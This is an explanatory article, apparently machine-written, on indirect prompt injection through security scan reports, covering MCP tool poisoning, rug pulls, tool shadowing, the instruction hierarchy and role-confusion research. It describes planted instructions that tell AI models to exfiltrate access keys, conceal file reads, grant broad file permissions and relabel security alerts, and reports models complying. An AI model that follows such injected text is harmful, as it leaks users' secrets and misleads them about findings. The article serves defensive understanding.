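# Indirect prompt injection through security scan results

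## Scanners, assistants and prompt injection

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a language model. The attacker writes instructions into material, such as a web page, an email or a line of source code, that a model later reads while working for somebody else. Security scan results can carry such instructions. In a typical case, a developer runs a scanner over a project and asks an AI assistant to explain the resulting list of forty problems. One entry quotes a line of the project that an attacker wrote and the developer may never have looked at. The line contains instructions addressed to AI systems, and the assistant carries them out using whatever access the developer has given it.

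### What a scanner produces

A scanner is a program that examines software, networks, logs or the descriptions of AI tools for security problems. Scanners for web applications log in as a user would, crawl from page to page, send requests and inspect the replies. Most work by pattern matching. *AI-powered scanner vulnerabilities*, a tutorial from the web security toolmaker PortSwigger, explains that these scanners compare pages with known signatures of weaknesses and do not understand what a page is about. Some newer scanners pass the pages to a language model, which interprets the text and chooses the next request. A pattern-matching scanner cannot follow a written instruction, but it copies the text into its report, and the danger begins when an assistant reads that report. With an AI-driven scanner, which also acts as the assistant, the danger begins during the scan.

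A finding is one problem that a scanner reports. Many scanners write their findings in a common file format, SARIF, and GitHub's *SARIF support for code scanning* lists the fields that the site uses. Each finding has a message, which becomes the title of the alert, and a location (a file with line and column numbers). It also points to the rule that the code broke. The rule has a severity score of up to 10 (over 9.0 is critical, 7.0 to 8.9 is high) and a help text, where suggested fixes usually go. The format can also hold a snippet of the offending code, so that a reader can see the evidence without opening the file.

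These fields come from different sources. GitHub notes that rules should seldom change, and that two projects run through the same scanner should show different results but the same rules. The help text and the score therefore come from whoever made the scanner. The file name, the snippet and often part of the message come from the scanned system, so anyone who could write to that system may have supplied them. Both kinds of field appear side by side in the report. GitHub accepts up to 25,000 results from one run and keeps the 5,000 most severe. Few people will read that many by hand, which is a good part of the appeal of giving them to an assistant.

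Suppose a scanner reports a password in line 40 of a configuration file, scores it 8.1 and quotes the line. In a comment after the password, an attacker tells any AI system that reads the file that the password is a dummy value approved by the security team, and instructs it to send the project's access keys to an outside address. The payload is the part of an attacker's text that states what the attacker wants done. Here it contains a claim to accept and an action to perform.

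### How the assistant reads it

An assistant is a product that uses a language model to answer a user's requests and may be able to use tools. The model takes in text and produces text. Its context is everything it receives at one time, including its standing instructions, the conversation so far and the output of any tools. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, treats the context as a list of messages. Each message has a role tag that marks its source: system for messages from OpenAI, developer for those from the application's builder, user for those from the user, assistant for the model's earlier replies, and tool for the output of a program. The application sets the tag, so an attacker who controls one line of a configuration file cannot change the tag on that line. The model may still treat text as coming from the source it sounds like,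 which is called role confusion. Before the model processes the messages, software converts them into a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

A model uses a tool by writing a tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as read a file or run a command. The surrounding software carries out the request and appends the output, called the tool result, to the conversation as a new message with the tool tag. The model then runs again on the longer context and may write another call. This cycle repeats until the model writes a message that ends its turn. An assistant that chooses and carries out a series of tool calls by itself is called an agent.

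In the example, the developer asks the model to explain the scan and fix what needs fixing. The model writes a call to open the report, and software opens it and adds the whole file, including the attacker's comment, to the context. On its next run, the model generates a reply from the developer's request, the scanner maker's help text and the attacker's comment.

The tag on the report correctly marks the text as tool output, but doesn't show that line 40 has a different author from the help text beneath it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), a review of 116 papers, reports that tool output typically goes back into an agent's context without any explicit marking of how far to trust it. If the developer pastes the report into the chat instead, the problem is worse, because the comment then arrives under the user's own tag. In that case,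 OpenAI wants its models to work out as best they can where the pasted material begins and ends, and to treat it as though the user had put it in quotation marks.

Many assistants reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting assistants to outside tools and data through programs called MCP servers. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the assistant's software requests a list of tools from a server, which returns each tool's name, input schema and tool description, a text explaining to the model what the tool does. A team can put a scanner behind such a server, and its findings then arrive like any other tool results. Tool descriptions also enter the context, so an attacker can put instructions in a description or other metadata, a variant called tool poisoning.

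The protocol requires software to distrust the properties that a tool declares about itself unless they come from a trusted server, and it recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call. A blog post about those properties (Model Context Protocol, 2026) also recommends treating anything that a tool treats as external as a potential source of untrusted content. By that standard, a scanner that quotes other people's code is a potential source of untrusted content even when its maker is trusted.

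### Direct and indirect injection

The name "prompt injection" dates from September 2022. Riley Goodside had asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to translate an English sentence into French. The sentence was an instruction to drop the translation and print a taunt, and GPT-3 printed the taunt, even when Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks. A day later, Willison (2022) proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. SQL injection targets programs that build database commands by joining their own text to a visitor's input. A visitor who types a fragment of the command language can get the database to run it. Willison observed that developers were building products on GPT-3 in the same way, by joining users' words to a fixed prompt.

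Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the visitor's data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. Willison hoped for an equivalent in language models, but added in April 2023 that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on their current architecture. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called the analogy with SQL injection dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). The article argues that the analogy leads security staff to expect a similar fix, even though a language model has no built-in boundary between data and instructions for such a fix to enforce.

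In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. A few days after Willison's post, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to any mention of remote work. People quickly found that the bot would follow their instructions, and one person got it to say "we will overthrow the president if he does not support remote work". This embarrassed the startup, but everyone involved was talking to the bot on their own behalf.

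In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim, and somebody else writes the prompt. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced this form in *Not what you've signed up for*. Their attacker has no access to the victim's assistant and plants text where the assistant is likely to retrieve it. They demonstrated such attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion engines and their own test applications. In the Bing Chat sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, instructions on a web page affected the model even when the user could not see them. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the CV for interview.

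Greshake and colleagues also describe user-driven injection, in which the victim copies text from the attacker's website and pastes it into a chatbot. The person who delivers the payload is still the victim, so direct and indirect injection differ in who wrote the instruction, not in where it appears in the context. A developer who pastes a scan report into a chat window is in the same position as that victim.

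The attacker gains the use of someone else's access. PortSwigger likens the attack to cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile website makes a logged-in visitor's browser send a request that the attacker could not have sent. Scanners are attractive intermediaries because they often run inside a company's internal network with authenticated sessions.

### Why the text is not ordinary malicious code

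Greshake and colleagues compare retrieved prompts to "arbitrary code". The comparison is fair as a warning about severity, but it can mislead about the mechanism. When an attacker gets ordinary code to run, a processor or a database engine executes exact commands. The comment in line 40 does nothing when the scanner copies it, a disk stores it or a browser displays it. It has an effect only if reading it changes what a model writes, and software or a person then acts on that output. For example, software may run a tool call, or a developer may believe a sentence the model wrote.

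PortSwigger describes the attack on AI-driven scanners in four steps. An attacker puts instructions into stored content, such as a blog comment. The scanner reads the comment during its crawl. The model treats the text as instructions to follow instead of data to examine. Nothing runs until the fourth step, when the scanner acts on the instructions by making tool calls or sending requests.

Because a model interprets the injected text, the attacker doesn't need exact syntax. Greshake and colleagues observed that describing a goal and leaving the details to the model may be enough. Success isn't guaranteed, however. The phrasing and framing of an instruction can significantly affect its chances, according to PortSwigger, and a bare command tends to do worse than one that looks like a legitimate request.

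The chain may still end in real code execution. An earlier revision of the MCP specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), warns that tools "represent arbitrary code execution". If an agent can run commands on the developer's machine and the model writes the command the attacker wanted, the software that executes it cannot determine from the command alone whether it originated with the attacker.

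### Three outcomes

Once the comment in line 40 has reached the model, the assistant may simply quote the payload. It reports the exposed password, tells the developer that the line also contains text aimed at AI systems and what instructions it contains, and does not act on them. This is the correct behaviour. OpenAI gives tool output and quoted text no authority by default, so a model should treat any instructions inside them as information. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, contains the same rule. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not follow them directly but should take their presence into account. One of OpenAI's examples is close to the scanning case. A user asks an assistant to apply the security procedures on a company wiki, where an attacker has added directives to switch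 off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator rights. The assistant should report the suspicious directives and ask before changing anything.

OpenAI also allows a model to ignore instructions that clearly have nothing to do with the task. When the instruction is planted in a scan report, it is better to report it, because it is evidence of an attack and a developer who has asked about security problems will want to know about it.

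It is worse if the assistant repeats the payload's claims as its own. It tells the developer that the password is an approved dummy value, and the developer moves on to the next finding. The assistant has made no improper tool call, so a log of its actions would show nothing unusual. OpenAI gives the example of a spam filter checking a comment that advertises a cryptocurrency. The comment includes a note to language models saying that it is relevant and not spam, and a model that approves it has accepted the advertiser's claim. Greshake and colleagues class such manipulated content separately from intrusions through other software, and worry that a model's authoritative tone will lead users to rely on it.

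The assistant may instead act on the payload by reading the access keys and sending them off. It can also act without a tool call. In another of OpenAI's examples, text on a web page tells visiting language models to include a link to a certain address in their answers, and a model that adds the link has done what the page's author wanted. This outcome can overlap with the previous one. If a website automatically publishes whatever its spam filter passes, a false verdict leads to an action without any further step by the model.

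OpenAI and Anthropic are describing intended behaviour here, and OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully match its document. OpenAI trains its models to give system instructions the highest priority, followed by those from developers, users and tools (*Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs*, 2026). Scan reports are hard to fit into any such ranking, because a developer who asks for fixes wants the assistant to follow some of what the report contains, such as advice to upgrade a library. Anthropic accepts that Claude might reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool. A good scanner fits that description, but its output includes text written by strangers.

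## How an attacker's text gets into a scan report

Even a good scanner has to collect other people's text to do its work. An attacker's text reaches the model in five stages: the attacker writes it, the scanner collects it, the report quotes it as evidence, the assistant retrieves the report, and software places the report in the context. At the first stage, plenty of information shows where the text came from, but very little of it reaches the model.

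### The five stages

The attacker first puts the text somewhere a scanner will look, and the location helps show who wrote it. An HTTP header, which is a line of information that a web server sends along with a page, comes from whoever runs the server. A blog comment comes from a visitor. A line of code comes from the person who committed it, and version-control software usually records a name. Hidden text, such as white type on a white background, also shows that the writer didn't intend it for human readers.

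The scanner then collects the text and may discard the formatting that hid it. In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) tested this with a fake council web page about bin collections that contained six instructions for AI assistants. Text extractors keep a page's words but ignore its styling, so white text, a hidden block and a one-pixel element came through as normal sentences, as did a visible note. The extractors dropped the other two, which were in an HTML comment and the alternative text of an image. A person looking at the page saw a subscription price of £52. The model received the same price and, further down, a request to tell the user that the subscription was free.

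Models seem more likely to follow injected instructions when those cues are removed. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) took 100 injected instructions from real websites and asked 13 models to summarise the pages in four formats. The models followed the instruction in 3.9% of runs on plain extracted text, 1.1% on HTML, 1.1% on a structured snapshot of the rendered page and 0.2% on the raw server response. The HTML and raw figures make those formats look safer than they are, because the long inputs overflowed some models' contexts and a fifth to a quarter of the runs failed. The snapshot is a fairer comparison because only 3.5% of its runs failed.

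At the third stage, the report quotes the text. It gives a location, such as a file and line number, which shows where the text was but not who put it there. The report omits most of the surrounding text and can put the quoted words in the same sentence as the scanner's own. In Snyk's *llm-security* (2026), a security company's published audit of an add-on for AI agents, the scanner gives the finding a code, a medium severity and a risk score of 0.90. The explanation underneath mixes the scanner's wording with harmless phrases from the add-on's own file, and only quotation marks separate them.

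The assistant then gets the report by opening a file, calling a scanner through an MCP server or reading what the user pastes. A report in a structured format still has its field names, so a program can tell a quoted snippet from the scanner maker's help text. Text copied from a terminal may no longer have those field names.

Finally, software places the report in the context under a single role tag, which is "tool" if the assistant fetched the report or "user" if the developer pasted it. The tag identifies only the tool or user that delivered the report, not whoever wrote the text in it.

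### Fields that outsiders can write

Every common kind of scan collects at least one field that an outsider can fill.

| What the scanner examines | Fields an outsider can fill | Who can write them |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools | Tool names, tool descriptions, input schemas | Whoever publishes or updates the MCP server |
| Websites | HTTP headers, page text, HTML comments, metadata | The site's operator, and visitors where they can post |
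| Networks | Service banners, domain records | Whoever runs the machine or owns the domain |
| Logs | Request paths, headers, cookies, user-agent strings | Anyone who can send a request |
| Error and bug trackers | Titles, error messages, steps to reproduce | Anyone who can file a report or trigger an error |
| Source code | Comments, file names, text constants | Contributors, and the authors of any library in the project |
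| Compiled programs | Readable strings | Whoever built the program |

A service banner is the greeting that a network service sends when another machine connects. It usually gives the service's name and version, but the operator can often change it. Some products already pass text like this straight to a model. For example, the site-checking service behind *Prompt injection in 2026* passes along headers, domain records and page text from other people's sites on every check.

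An attacker's text can get into a scan report without anything looking odd. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes an attack on an AI agent that tests the security of servers. The attacker's server first replies with the ordinary headers of a common web framework. The agent then requests the full page, as any tester would, and that page contains the prompt injection.

Logs are the easiest route for an attacker, who only has to send a request. Web servers often record the user-agent string, which normally identifies the browser but can contain anything the sender writes. GreyNoise Labs' *Weekly OAST (Well-known Out-of-band Interaction Domains) Report* (2026), which is labelled "AI-generated", counts web addresses that alert the sender when a vulnerable machine contacts them. In one week of February 2026, the company's sensors received 4,331 of these from outsiders in request bodies, about 2,100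 in paths, 1,272 in header values, 383 in cookies and 122 in user-agent strings. The addresses were not prompts, but they show how many fields a stranger can write to. Researchers have used the user-agent field to get instructions to Google's Gemini Cloud Assist, which explains logs.

A bug report is a natural place for instructions, because a good one lists the steps that reproduce the fault. Willison discusses an example report with instructions for a coding agent to run a short script and provide the output. The script would send the project's latest changes to an outside server.

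Attackers can also put text in source code that is meant for the AI analyzing it. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes scripts, found on the company's hosting platform in March of that year, that tried to manipulate its AI detection systems. Cloudflare's researchers measured the effect on various models by taking scripts they already knew were malicious and adding comments with notices addressed to AI. Malware authors have tried the same method in the readable strings of compiled programs.

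### How common such text is

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and reviewed the matches, partly by hand. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Another 3,312 injections came from Censys and Shodan, two search engines built from scans of internet-connected machines, so these were already in scan results. About half of the combined 15,387 injections were in HTTP headers. A person viewing the pages would not have seen 87% of the injections.

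Few of these texts would endanger a developer. More than half were meant to disrupt whatever was reading the page, mostly with requests for random numbers or other nonsense. About 4,100 were instructions to AI systems not to reuse personal or copyrighted material. Only 157 contained command-style attacks, such as orders to delete files or database tables, and 13 contained requests for secrets or for the model's standing instructions.

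*Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026), a study for the security company Signals Corps, covered only the headers of 217 million responses, a tenth of the September 2026 crawl. It found that 7,959 sites sent a header meant for AI systems, and nearly all of these headers pointed to another resource, such as a guide for agents or an MCP server. Thirty sites sent injection attempts, of which 22 were pranks. Khodayari and colleagues found far more header injections in the earlier study, 7,887, but they counted every copy, from scanner indexes as well as the crawl, while Andrews counted sites. One template in the earlier study, for example, appears 1,463 times on two hosts.

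These headers can reach a model without anybody looking for them. When Andrews tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an everyday task such as checking whether a site was up brought the test headers into the model's context. The models did not act on the headers by default.

Both counts probably miss the most dangerous texts. A phrase search finds text that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions, but can miss text written as a plausible technical requirement. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed disguised or non-English wording, and pages that a server shows only to particular AI agents. Serving such pages would not be hard. Andrews found 136 sites whose headers labelled the visitor as an AI bot.

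*Prompt injection in 2026* goes further and argues that nobody has measured the share of injection attempts because an attempt looks the same as ordinary text. The two counts show that this is too pessimistic for crude attempts, though it is fair for careful ones. Neither study covered tool descriptions, logs or private code, so nobody can infer from these counts how often a scan report contains a payload.

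### Why the report has to quote it

Scanners raise false alarms, and developers cannot check a finding without evidence. A developer who reads only "prompt injection, line 12" cannot tell whether somebody planted an instruction there or wrote a tutorial about prompt injection. A phrase search by Khodayari and colleagues produced 31,206 matches, and slightly under half were real injections. To sort them, the reviewers used a window of 1,000 characters around each match, and sometimes opened the page itself. Andrews calculated that a detector relying on header names alone would have wrongly flagged 910 sites.

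A scanner can correctly flag a payload and still pass it to the model reading the report, because the model receives both the warning and the payload. The warning may help the model recognise the attack, but recognising it doesn't always stop the model from complying. In six of the runs by Khodayari and colleagues, a model identified the malicious instruction and followed it anyway, in one case by switching to German.

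A report could give a finding's location without the text. Somebody would then have to open the file to judge the finding, and if the developer gave that job to the assistant, the payload would enter its context from the file instead.

### Tool poisoning

If an attacker writes a tool's description, a model will read it wherever the tool is installed, because tool descriptions are meant for models. A log line reaches a model only if someone chooses to include it in the model's input.

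*MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025), by the AI security company Invariant Labs, introduced the term "tool poisoning" and listed Anthropic, OpenAI, the automation service Zapier and the code editor Cursor as susceptible. The demonstration used a tool that adds two numbers. Its code was harmless, but its description contained instructions for the model to read Cursor's own MCP settings and a key file for logging in to other machines before using the tool, then pass their contents to it in an extra input labelled as a side note. The model was also instructed not to mention the files and to give the user a detailed explanation of addition instead.

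The model in Cursor followed the instructions. When the user asked for a sum, it read the files and wrote a tool call with their contents in the side note. That call delivers the contents to whoever runs the server. Cursor's interface showed that the tool existed but didn't show its description, so the user was unlikely to spot the problem beforehand.

Two variants are nastier. In a rug pull, the server's owner changes a tool's description after the user has approved the tool. In tool shadowing, a description on one server alters how the model uses a tool from another. In one example, the description of a second version of the adding tool claimed that all email had to go to a certain address for technical reasons. The model then sent the user's messages there through a legitimate email tool, even when the user had named a different recipient. Willison blames the readiness of language models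 to "trust anything that can send them convincing sounding tokens".

The security firm Trail of Bits calls the attack "line jumping" because a tool's description can affect the model before any tool is used. The firm's *Jumping the line* explains that descriptions enter the context as soon as the assistant's software connects to a server, so a poisoned description can work even if nobody uses the tool it describes. In the firm's example, the description claimed that the user's computer ran an obscure operating system on which every command needed a special prefix. The prefix gave every account on the machine read and write access to the user's home folder. Claude Desktop was among the applications that followed the instruction when using other tools.

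This weakens the protocol's main safeguard, which is the user's consent to each tool call. The user is never asked to approve the poisoned tool because it is never called. They see only a request to run a command through a trusted tool, and Trail of Bits points out that people often consult assistants about subjects they don't know well enough to notice a harmful addition. The firm also warns that a tool's description could make a model suppress or relabel security alerts, so the model could misreport a scan even if the scan report contained no text from the attacker.

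### What MCP-Scan and similar scanners print

Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) describes a scanner for the problem, which the company released ten days after its warning. MCP-Scan finds the configuration files of the assistants on a machine, connects to the servers listed there and retrieves their tool descriptions. It checks the descriptions with local rules and sends them to the company's detection models. To catch rug pulls, it stores a hash of each tool, a short fingerprint that changes if the description does. To catch shadowing, it looks for descriptions that refer to tools on other servers.

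Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* lists the possible scan results. Code E001 means that a tool description contains a prompt injection, and the reference advises deactivating the tool immediately. A milder code, W001, covers suspicious words such as "crucial" and "important", which honest programmers also use. A developer who gets a W001 therefore has to see the description to judge whether it is an attack.

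MCP-Scan also has an inspect command, which prints the tool descriptions without checking them. Invariant Labs recommended it as the next step after a scan flagged something. This is sensible for a person reading the output in a terminal, but if they copy it into an assistant, the assistant gets the whole payload without the scanner's verdict.

Snyk now maintains the program as Agent Scan. According to Snyk's *Agent Scan* documentation, the `inspect` command still prints descriptions "without verification", and scan results are available as formatted text or JSON. The chat application TypingMind reproduces newer documentation on its page *Snyk Agent Scan*, which covers version 0.6 and later. These versions report scored risks with evidence fields and have an option to print full descriptions.

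Both sets of documentation prominently warn about what a scan may run. To retrieve descriptions, the scanner has to start local MCP servers by executing the commands in their configuration, so Snyk recommends a sandbox for untrusted servers and asks for consent by default. The newer documentation adds that the output format may change without notice. Neither set warns that the printed descriptions may contain instructions that an assistant could follow, and neither does the page for Cisco's *MCP Scanner*, a comparable program with five output formats that range from a short summary to raw JSON. A smaller scanner, *mcpscan*, writes SARIF files for GitHub's code scanning, so its findings can appear in the same fields as any others.

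The omission matters more because models, as well as people, can read the output. TypingMind invites users to connect Agent Scan to any chat model they like, although its listing for Agent Scan shows no callable tools. Snyk's *How to Detect Tool Poisoning in MCP Server Security* (2025) shows MCP-Scan catching a package-search tool whose description contains instructions for the model to read a settings file and send an access token to an outside address. The article also promotes Snyk's own MCP server, which lets an assistant such as GitHub Copilot run scans and work on the fixes. Those scans cover code and the libraries it depends on, which can also contain comments written by strangers.

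### The add_event example

Suppose a developer has installed a calendar server with a tool called add_event. The tool works properly. Its description covers how to create an event, but it also includes an instruction, with a technical-sounding reason, for any assistant to first read a settings file on the developer's machine and copy its contents into one of the event's fields. The file contains access keys for other services, and the server's owner receives every event, so an assistant that obeys will hand over the keys while making an ordinary booking.

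The developer scans the machine. The scanner flags add_event for tool poisoning, recommends deactivating it and quotes its description as evidence. The developer pastes the report into an assistant that can read files and use tools, and writes "explain these results and fix what you can".

The scanner worked correctly when it retrieved the description from the calendar server and put it in the report under the tool's name, with an issue code. After the developer pastes the report, the developer's eight words, the scanner's result and the attacker's instruction are all in one message with the user's role tag. If the calendar server is still connected, the description is in the context a second time, in the assistant's list of tools.

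A good assistant would explain that add_event is poisoned, describe the instructions in the text and offer to remove the server. But to remove it, the assistant may need to open the developer's MCP configuration file. If that is the file named in the description, removing the server would start with the same tool call as the attack.

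## Why a model can take quoted text for an instruction

If the assistant in the add_event example had fetched the scan report itself, the attacker's text would have arrived under the tool tag instead of the developer's user tag. That would be only somewhat safer, because the model processes all its messages as one long text and the tag is just one clue to how it should treat each part.

### One sequence of tokens

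A chat window shows a conversation as separate turns. Behind it, software joins the system instructions, the user's messages, the tool results and the model's earlier replies into one sequence of tokens. From that sequence the model calculates how likely each possible token is to come next:

p(next token | system text + user text + tool result)

The vertical bar means "given". Software chooses a token using these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply or tool call is complete. Anything to the right of the bar can influence the choice. The developer's request to fix the findings makes some tool calls more likely, and a sentence in the quoted description of add_event can do the same, because both are inputs to the same calculation.

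Role tags are tokens in this sequence too. *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces them to a formatting trick. In 2020, GPT-3 might respond to a question with another question, since that was a plausible continuation of the text. People got answers by laying out their prompts like a script, with a label for each speaker. ChatGPT turned the labels into tags that software inserts. The tool tag came later, at first for the results of simple functions and then for everything an agent fetches from outside.

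An attacker usually cannot forge a real tag, because the provider's software neutralises tag characters typed into a chat, for example by splitting them into several ordinary tokens. Text in add_event's description therefore cannot close the tool message and open a genuine user message. But a correct tag protects the developer only if the model gives it enough weight relative to everything else in the sequence.

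Nothing outside the token sequence identifies who wrote each part, and the individual words don't carry that information either. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) points out that an ordinary model first converts a token into the same list of numbers, called an embedding, wherever the token appears. The word "read" starts with the same embedding in a developer's request and in a poisoned tool description. The model has to work out from the surrounding tokens whether the word belongs to an instruction to carry out or to text to examine.

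How hard it is to tell quoted text from an instruction depends on how the report arrived. If the assistant fetched it, tags in the sequence mark it as tool output, and a short program could use them to pick out the add_event description. A model that obeys the description has failed to use those tags. If the developer pasted the report, the only clues are features such as quotation marks and field names, which an attacker can imitate. Better training could help a model use correct tags, but it can't recover who wrote the text if the sequence doesn't record it.

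### What a database does differently

The standard fix for SQL injection is called a parameterised query. When a shop's website looks up a customer by name, it sends the database a command with a gap in it, in effect "find the customer called ___", and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the gap. If a visitor types a command to delete the customer table, the database searches for a customer with that text as their name and finds no match.

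Processors have a comparable protection. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes how a computer can keep code in memory that cannot be altered and data in memory that cannot be executed, so an attacker who gets instructions into the data cannot run them.

Both protections rely on a distinction that already exists in the machine, which is why David C objects to the comparison with SQL injection. In a language model, "there is only ever 'next token'". Filters that look for attacks, markings around untrusted text and training that favours instructions over data are all attempts to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it.

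In the article, David C prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, a program that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its privileges. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. On this view, teams should make attacks less likely and less damaging, and should not use a model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

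Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn this view into a theorem. Imagine guessing from a model's internal representation of a piece of text whether the text came from a trusted source. Trusted and untrusted text each produce a range of representations, and the best possible guesser goes wrong where the two ranges overlap. If both sources are equally common, the standard formula for its error rate is

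lowest possible error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. At a TV of 0.98, even a perfect guesser is wrong 1% of the time. Pant and colleagues conclude that perfect prevention is impossible inside a model that processes both kinds of text through shared representations with no enforced separation.

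The theorem does not specify how large the overlap is in any particular model. A 1% error would be acceptable in plenty of software, but it is less acceptable in security because attackers choose their inputs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that if the separation is only probabilistic, an attacker can use an optimiser to search for texts that get past it.

### The instruction hierarchy

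OpenAI ranks sources, with tool output last, and calls this ranking the instruction hierarchy. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposed it and compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every instruction with full privileges.

The ranking applies when instructions conflict. A developer's car sales bot should speak Spanish if a user asks, because the request fits its job, but it should not comply if the user tells it to forget its instructions and sell a car for a dollar. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a model could avoid injections by never following lower-ranked instructions, but it would then be much worse at following instructions in general.

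For web pages and tool results, however, the researchers chose the strict rule of assuming that every instruction there conflicted with the user's wishes. They trained a second model to write injections into search results, then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give the answer it would have given without them. This training made the safe continuation more probable, but the model still processed injected text the same way as the user's request because it had no separate channel for data.

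The training improved robustness by up to 63% on the main tests, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack that the researchers had deliberately left out of training, including injections in the results of tools other than a web browser. Describing the ranking in a system message, without the training, helped far less. The trained model sometimes refused harmless requests that resembled attacks, and Wallace and colleagues expected that powerful attacks would still succeed.

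Ordinary training data may strengthen the same tendency. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) notes that much of this data is now logged conversations and agent runs, in which the model usually does what the system and user messages ask. A model trained on them learns to give more influence to text tagged as system or user. The paper concludes that software must assign tags correctly, since an attacker's text gains influence if it is given a privileged tag. This is a good reason to have an assistant fetch a scan report rather than paste the report into a user message.

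### Measuring the separation

Researchers have tried to measure how well models keep instructions and data apart. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, define a model g as having two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. They take a task s, some data d and an unrelated extra instruction x, called a probe. Their separation score is

sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

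Here g(s, x + d) is the range of answers the model gives when the probe is in the data, and g(s + x, d) is the range when the probe is in the instructions. D measures how different the two ranges are, and E averages the result over many examples. A model that joined its two inputs together would give the same answers either way and score zero, while one that always treated data as data would usually answer very differently in the two cases and score high.

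Nobody can calculate this exactly for a real model because there are far too many possible answers. The researchers therefore use probes with a one-word answer that is unlikely to appear otherwise. In one example, the model must judge whether a text about a product launch is positive or negative, and the text ends by asking what a group of crows is called. If the reply includes the word "murder", the model has answered the question instead of judging the text's sentiment. The practical score covers only cases in which the model gives the word when the probe is a proper instruction, and it measures how often the model leaves the word out when the probe is in the data.

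"Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?" introduces a dataset of 9,160 cases, each with a probe instruction hidden in the data, and reports tests of nine models. A higher score means the model carried out fewer of the hidden probes. Without special prompting, scores ranged from 13.3% for Microsoft's small Phi-3 model to 73.2% for Google's even smaller Gemma-2B. GPT-4 scored 20.8%, so it carried out roughly four in five probes. Within a model family, the less capable model tended to score higher, perhaps because a stronger one can do the assigned task and also answer the stray question. A carefully worded prompt raised GPT-4's score to 95.3%, which still left hundreds of failures.

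These scores are less useful than the finding that greater capability alone did not improve separation. None of the nine models had a separate input for data, so Zverev and colleagues put the task in the system message and the data in the user message. Companies train models to do what users ask, so a model that answers a question in a user message is often behaving correctly. GPT-4 helped to write the dataset, which may have inflated its best result. All nine models are also old.

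The definition also assumes that somebody can say in advance which text is an instruction and which is data. This is easy for a question about crows in a product review, but harder for a scan report, because the developer wants the assistant to follow some of the report's advice. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* lists a precise definition of the separation between instructions and data as an open research question.

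Researchers cannot tell why a model failed from a score based on its answers. The model may have mistaken the probe for part of the user's request, or it may have recognized that the probe came from the data and answered it anyway. Researchers have to look inside the model to distinguish the two.

### Role probes

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, ICML 2026) argues that the model mistakes the source of the text. The paper relies on role probes. As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict some property of the token from those numbers. A role probe is a linear probe that predicts which tag the token is under.

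In real conversations, tags and style go together. Text under the user tag is full of questions and requests, so a classifier trained on real chats might learn to spot questions and ignore the tag. To avoid this, Ye and colleagues took 250 non-conversational passages from large collections of web text and other documents, and put each one under five different tags: system, user, tool, the model's reasoning and its final answer. The words were the same each time, so a probe could succeed only by picking up the effect of the tag. They also inserted filler text so that a token's position would not reveal its tag. They trained a separate probe for each layer and mostly report results from the middle of the model.

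They then applied the probes to a short conversation about growing tomatoes, generated with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct tags, the probe classified the model's reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85%. Removing every tag should have made this figure fall sharply, but it was still 83%. When the researchers put the whole conversation under a user tag, it was 85%, and the probability that the same text was user text was only 2%. The writing style evidently had the same effect on the model's internal state as the tag did.

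The test closest to prompt injection ran four open models on people's messages from 200 real conversations. The researchers measured how strongly the messages registered as user text, first under the correct tag and then with the conversations under a tool tag.

| Model | Registers as user, under a user tag | Registers as user, under a tool tag | Registers as tool, under a tool tag |
|---|---|---|---|
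| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The middle column runs from 76% to 88%, but it would be close to zero if the tag determined the result. The tool tag has some effect, since the same messages scored higher as tool text under it (the last column) than under a user tag (0% to 5%), but style has a much larger effect. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion.

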